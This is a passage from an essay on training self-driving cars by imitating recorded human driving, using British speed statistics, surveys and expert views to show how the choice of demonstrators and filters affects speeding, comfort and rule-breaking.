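Roadside measurements avoid the problem of people misdescribing their own driving. In the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), automatic counters recorded these car speeds in 2024:

| Road | Limit | Average speed | Over the limit | More than 10 mph over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph roads | 30 mph | 30 mph | 43% | 4% |
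| Single carriageways with the national limit | 60 mph | 51 mph | 9% | 1% |
| Motorways | 70 mph | 68 mph | 44% | 7% |

The department chose places where drivers were free to pick their speed, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras. It expects speeding across the whole network to be less common.

A cloned policy that samples from the drivers' speeds on a 30 mph road will speed 43% of the time, while one that predicts their average speed will drive at about 30 mph, roughly within the limit. Two developers could therefore use the same recordings and produce cars that differ considerably in how closely they keep to the speed limit.

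In the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026), 73% of residents say they speed on main highways at least some of the time. This survey figure is the share of people who say they ever speed, while the British figures are the share of cars speeding as they pass a counter.

Police records are a poor guide to how common speeding is. Auto Express's *Speeding hits an all-time high! Over 2.5 million drivers caught in 2024* reports that the number of drivers caught speeding in England and Wales rose 9% in a year. Over the same year, the measured share of cars speeding on Britain's 30 mph roads fell from 44% to 43%. The police also caught more than 40,000 people using a mobile phone at the wheel. A policy trained to imitate a driver distracted by a phone can learn to brake late.

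Drivers don't necessarily approve of how they drive. Business Motoring's *Summer months see speeding spike as police find drivers doubling limit* reports polling by the RAC, a British motoring organization, in which 55% of drivers believed the UK had a culture of speeding. In a separate poll, 86% supported measures against excessive speeding. The two results don't prove hypocrisy, since someone who does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone may not consider that excessive. But software that inferred people's values from their speeds alone would miss their support for enforcement.

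Some speeding may not be a considered choice. The British government's road-safety campaign THINK!, in *Speed. Check it or regret it* (2026), attributes some of young men's driving to overconfidence and momentary pressures such as being in a rush, having friends in the car or responding to other traffic.

### When breaking a rule helps other people

Some rule-breaking may help traffic flow, though most of the support for this comes from expert opinion. When Suryana and colleagues asked specialists about the car stuck behind a cyclist, only one, an expert in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said it should stay there. Several others thought it should cross the double yellow line. They argued that a car following closely could stress the cyclist, and that holding up traffic could create new risks.

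One specialist also argued that a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, when keeping strictly to it would increase the risk. The British measurements suggest that this would rarely require speeding on an ordinary free-flowing road, since average speeds there are at or below the limit. It would require speeding more often at the 20 mph sites, where 76% of cars exceeded the limit, although the Department for Transport warns that these sites aren't typical of 20 mph roads.

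The robotaxi riders' accounts of being cut off and braking hard are first-hand evidence that a car can be too passive for local traffic. But a driver can often be more assertive without breaking the law, for instance by moving off promptly when it has the right of way. Neither the rider interviews nor the specialist interviews measured whether illegal maneuvers reduced crashes.

The specialist who favored matching traffic speed still wanted automated cars to obey the rules at roundabouts, even where human drivers routinely ignore them. To apply both judgments to recordings of human driving, a developer would need to know what each violation achieved and whom it endangered, as well as how many drivers committed it.

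### Choosing whom to record

Drivers differ enough that a car trained by imitation will behave differently depending on whose driving it copies. In *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2025), two people drove the same car over the same section of road. One took 300 seconds and made sharper movements, especially sideways, while the other drove more smoothly and took 400 seconds.

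Suppose a policy learns both styles and picks one for each trip, in proportion to each style's share of the recordings. With equal numbers of recordings, the average trip takes 350 seconds. If three-quarters come from the smoother driver, it takes 375. Changing the mix therefore has much the same effect as changing the weight on comfort in a written formula, although the theorem on pooled experts showed that a mixture can miss a better compromise.

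Driving behavior also varies with time and place. On 30 mph roads in Britain, 42% of cars exceed the limit during the day and 56% at night. Specialists in the study by Suryana and colleagues noted that yielding customs vary by region, and one said that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist traveling below 10 mph in a situation where others assumed a strict ban.

A developer could keep only recordings of driving within the speed limit, but this would also reduce the share of night driving in the training set. Of 1,000 daytime and 1,000 nighttime recordings on those roads, the filter would keep about 580 daytime and 440 nighttime ones, so night driving would fall from half of the set to 43%. A filter that allowed up to 10 mph over the limit would keep about 96% of all the recordings, but the training set would then include some speeding.

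Different groups of demonstrators have different priorities. Owners can record their own driving, but many may prefer a car that drives more calmly than they do. Professional drivers may be smoother and more careful, but their employer's instructions will influence how they drive. A developer could instead ask passengers to rate many drivers and then copy the highest-rated ones, which would directly address Basu and colleagues' objection.

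A car's driving style also affects people outside it. The studies of preferred driving style covered how people wanted to be driven, but none covered how cyclists, pedestrians or oncoming drivers wanted the car to behave around them. If passengers alone choose the demonstrators, their ratings will influence how small a gap the car leaves for an oncoming driver when it pulls out around the van.
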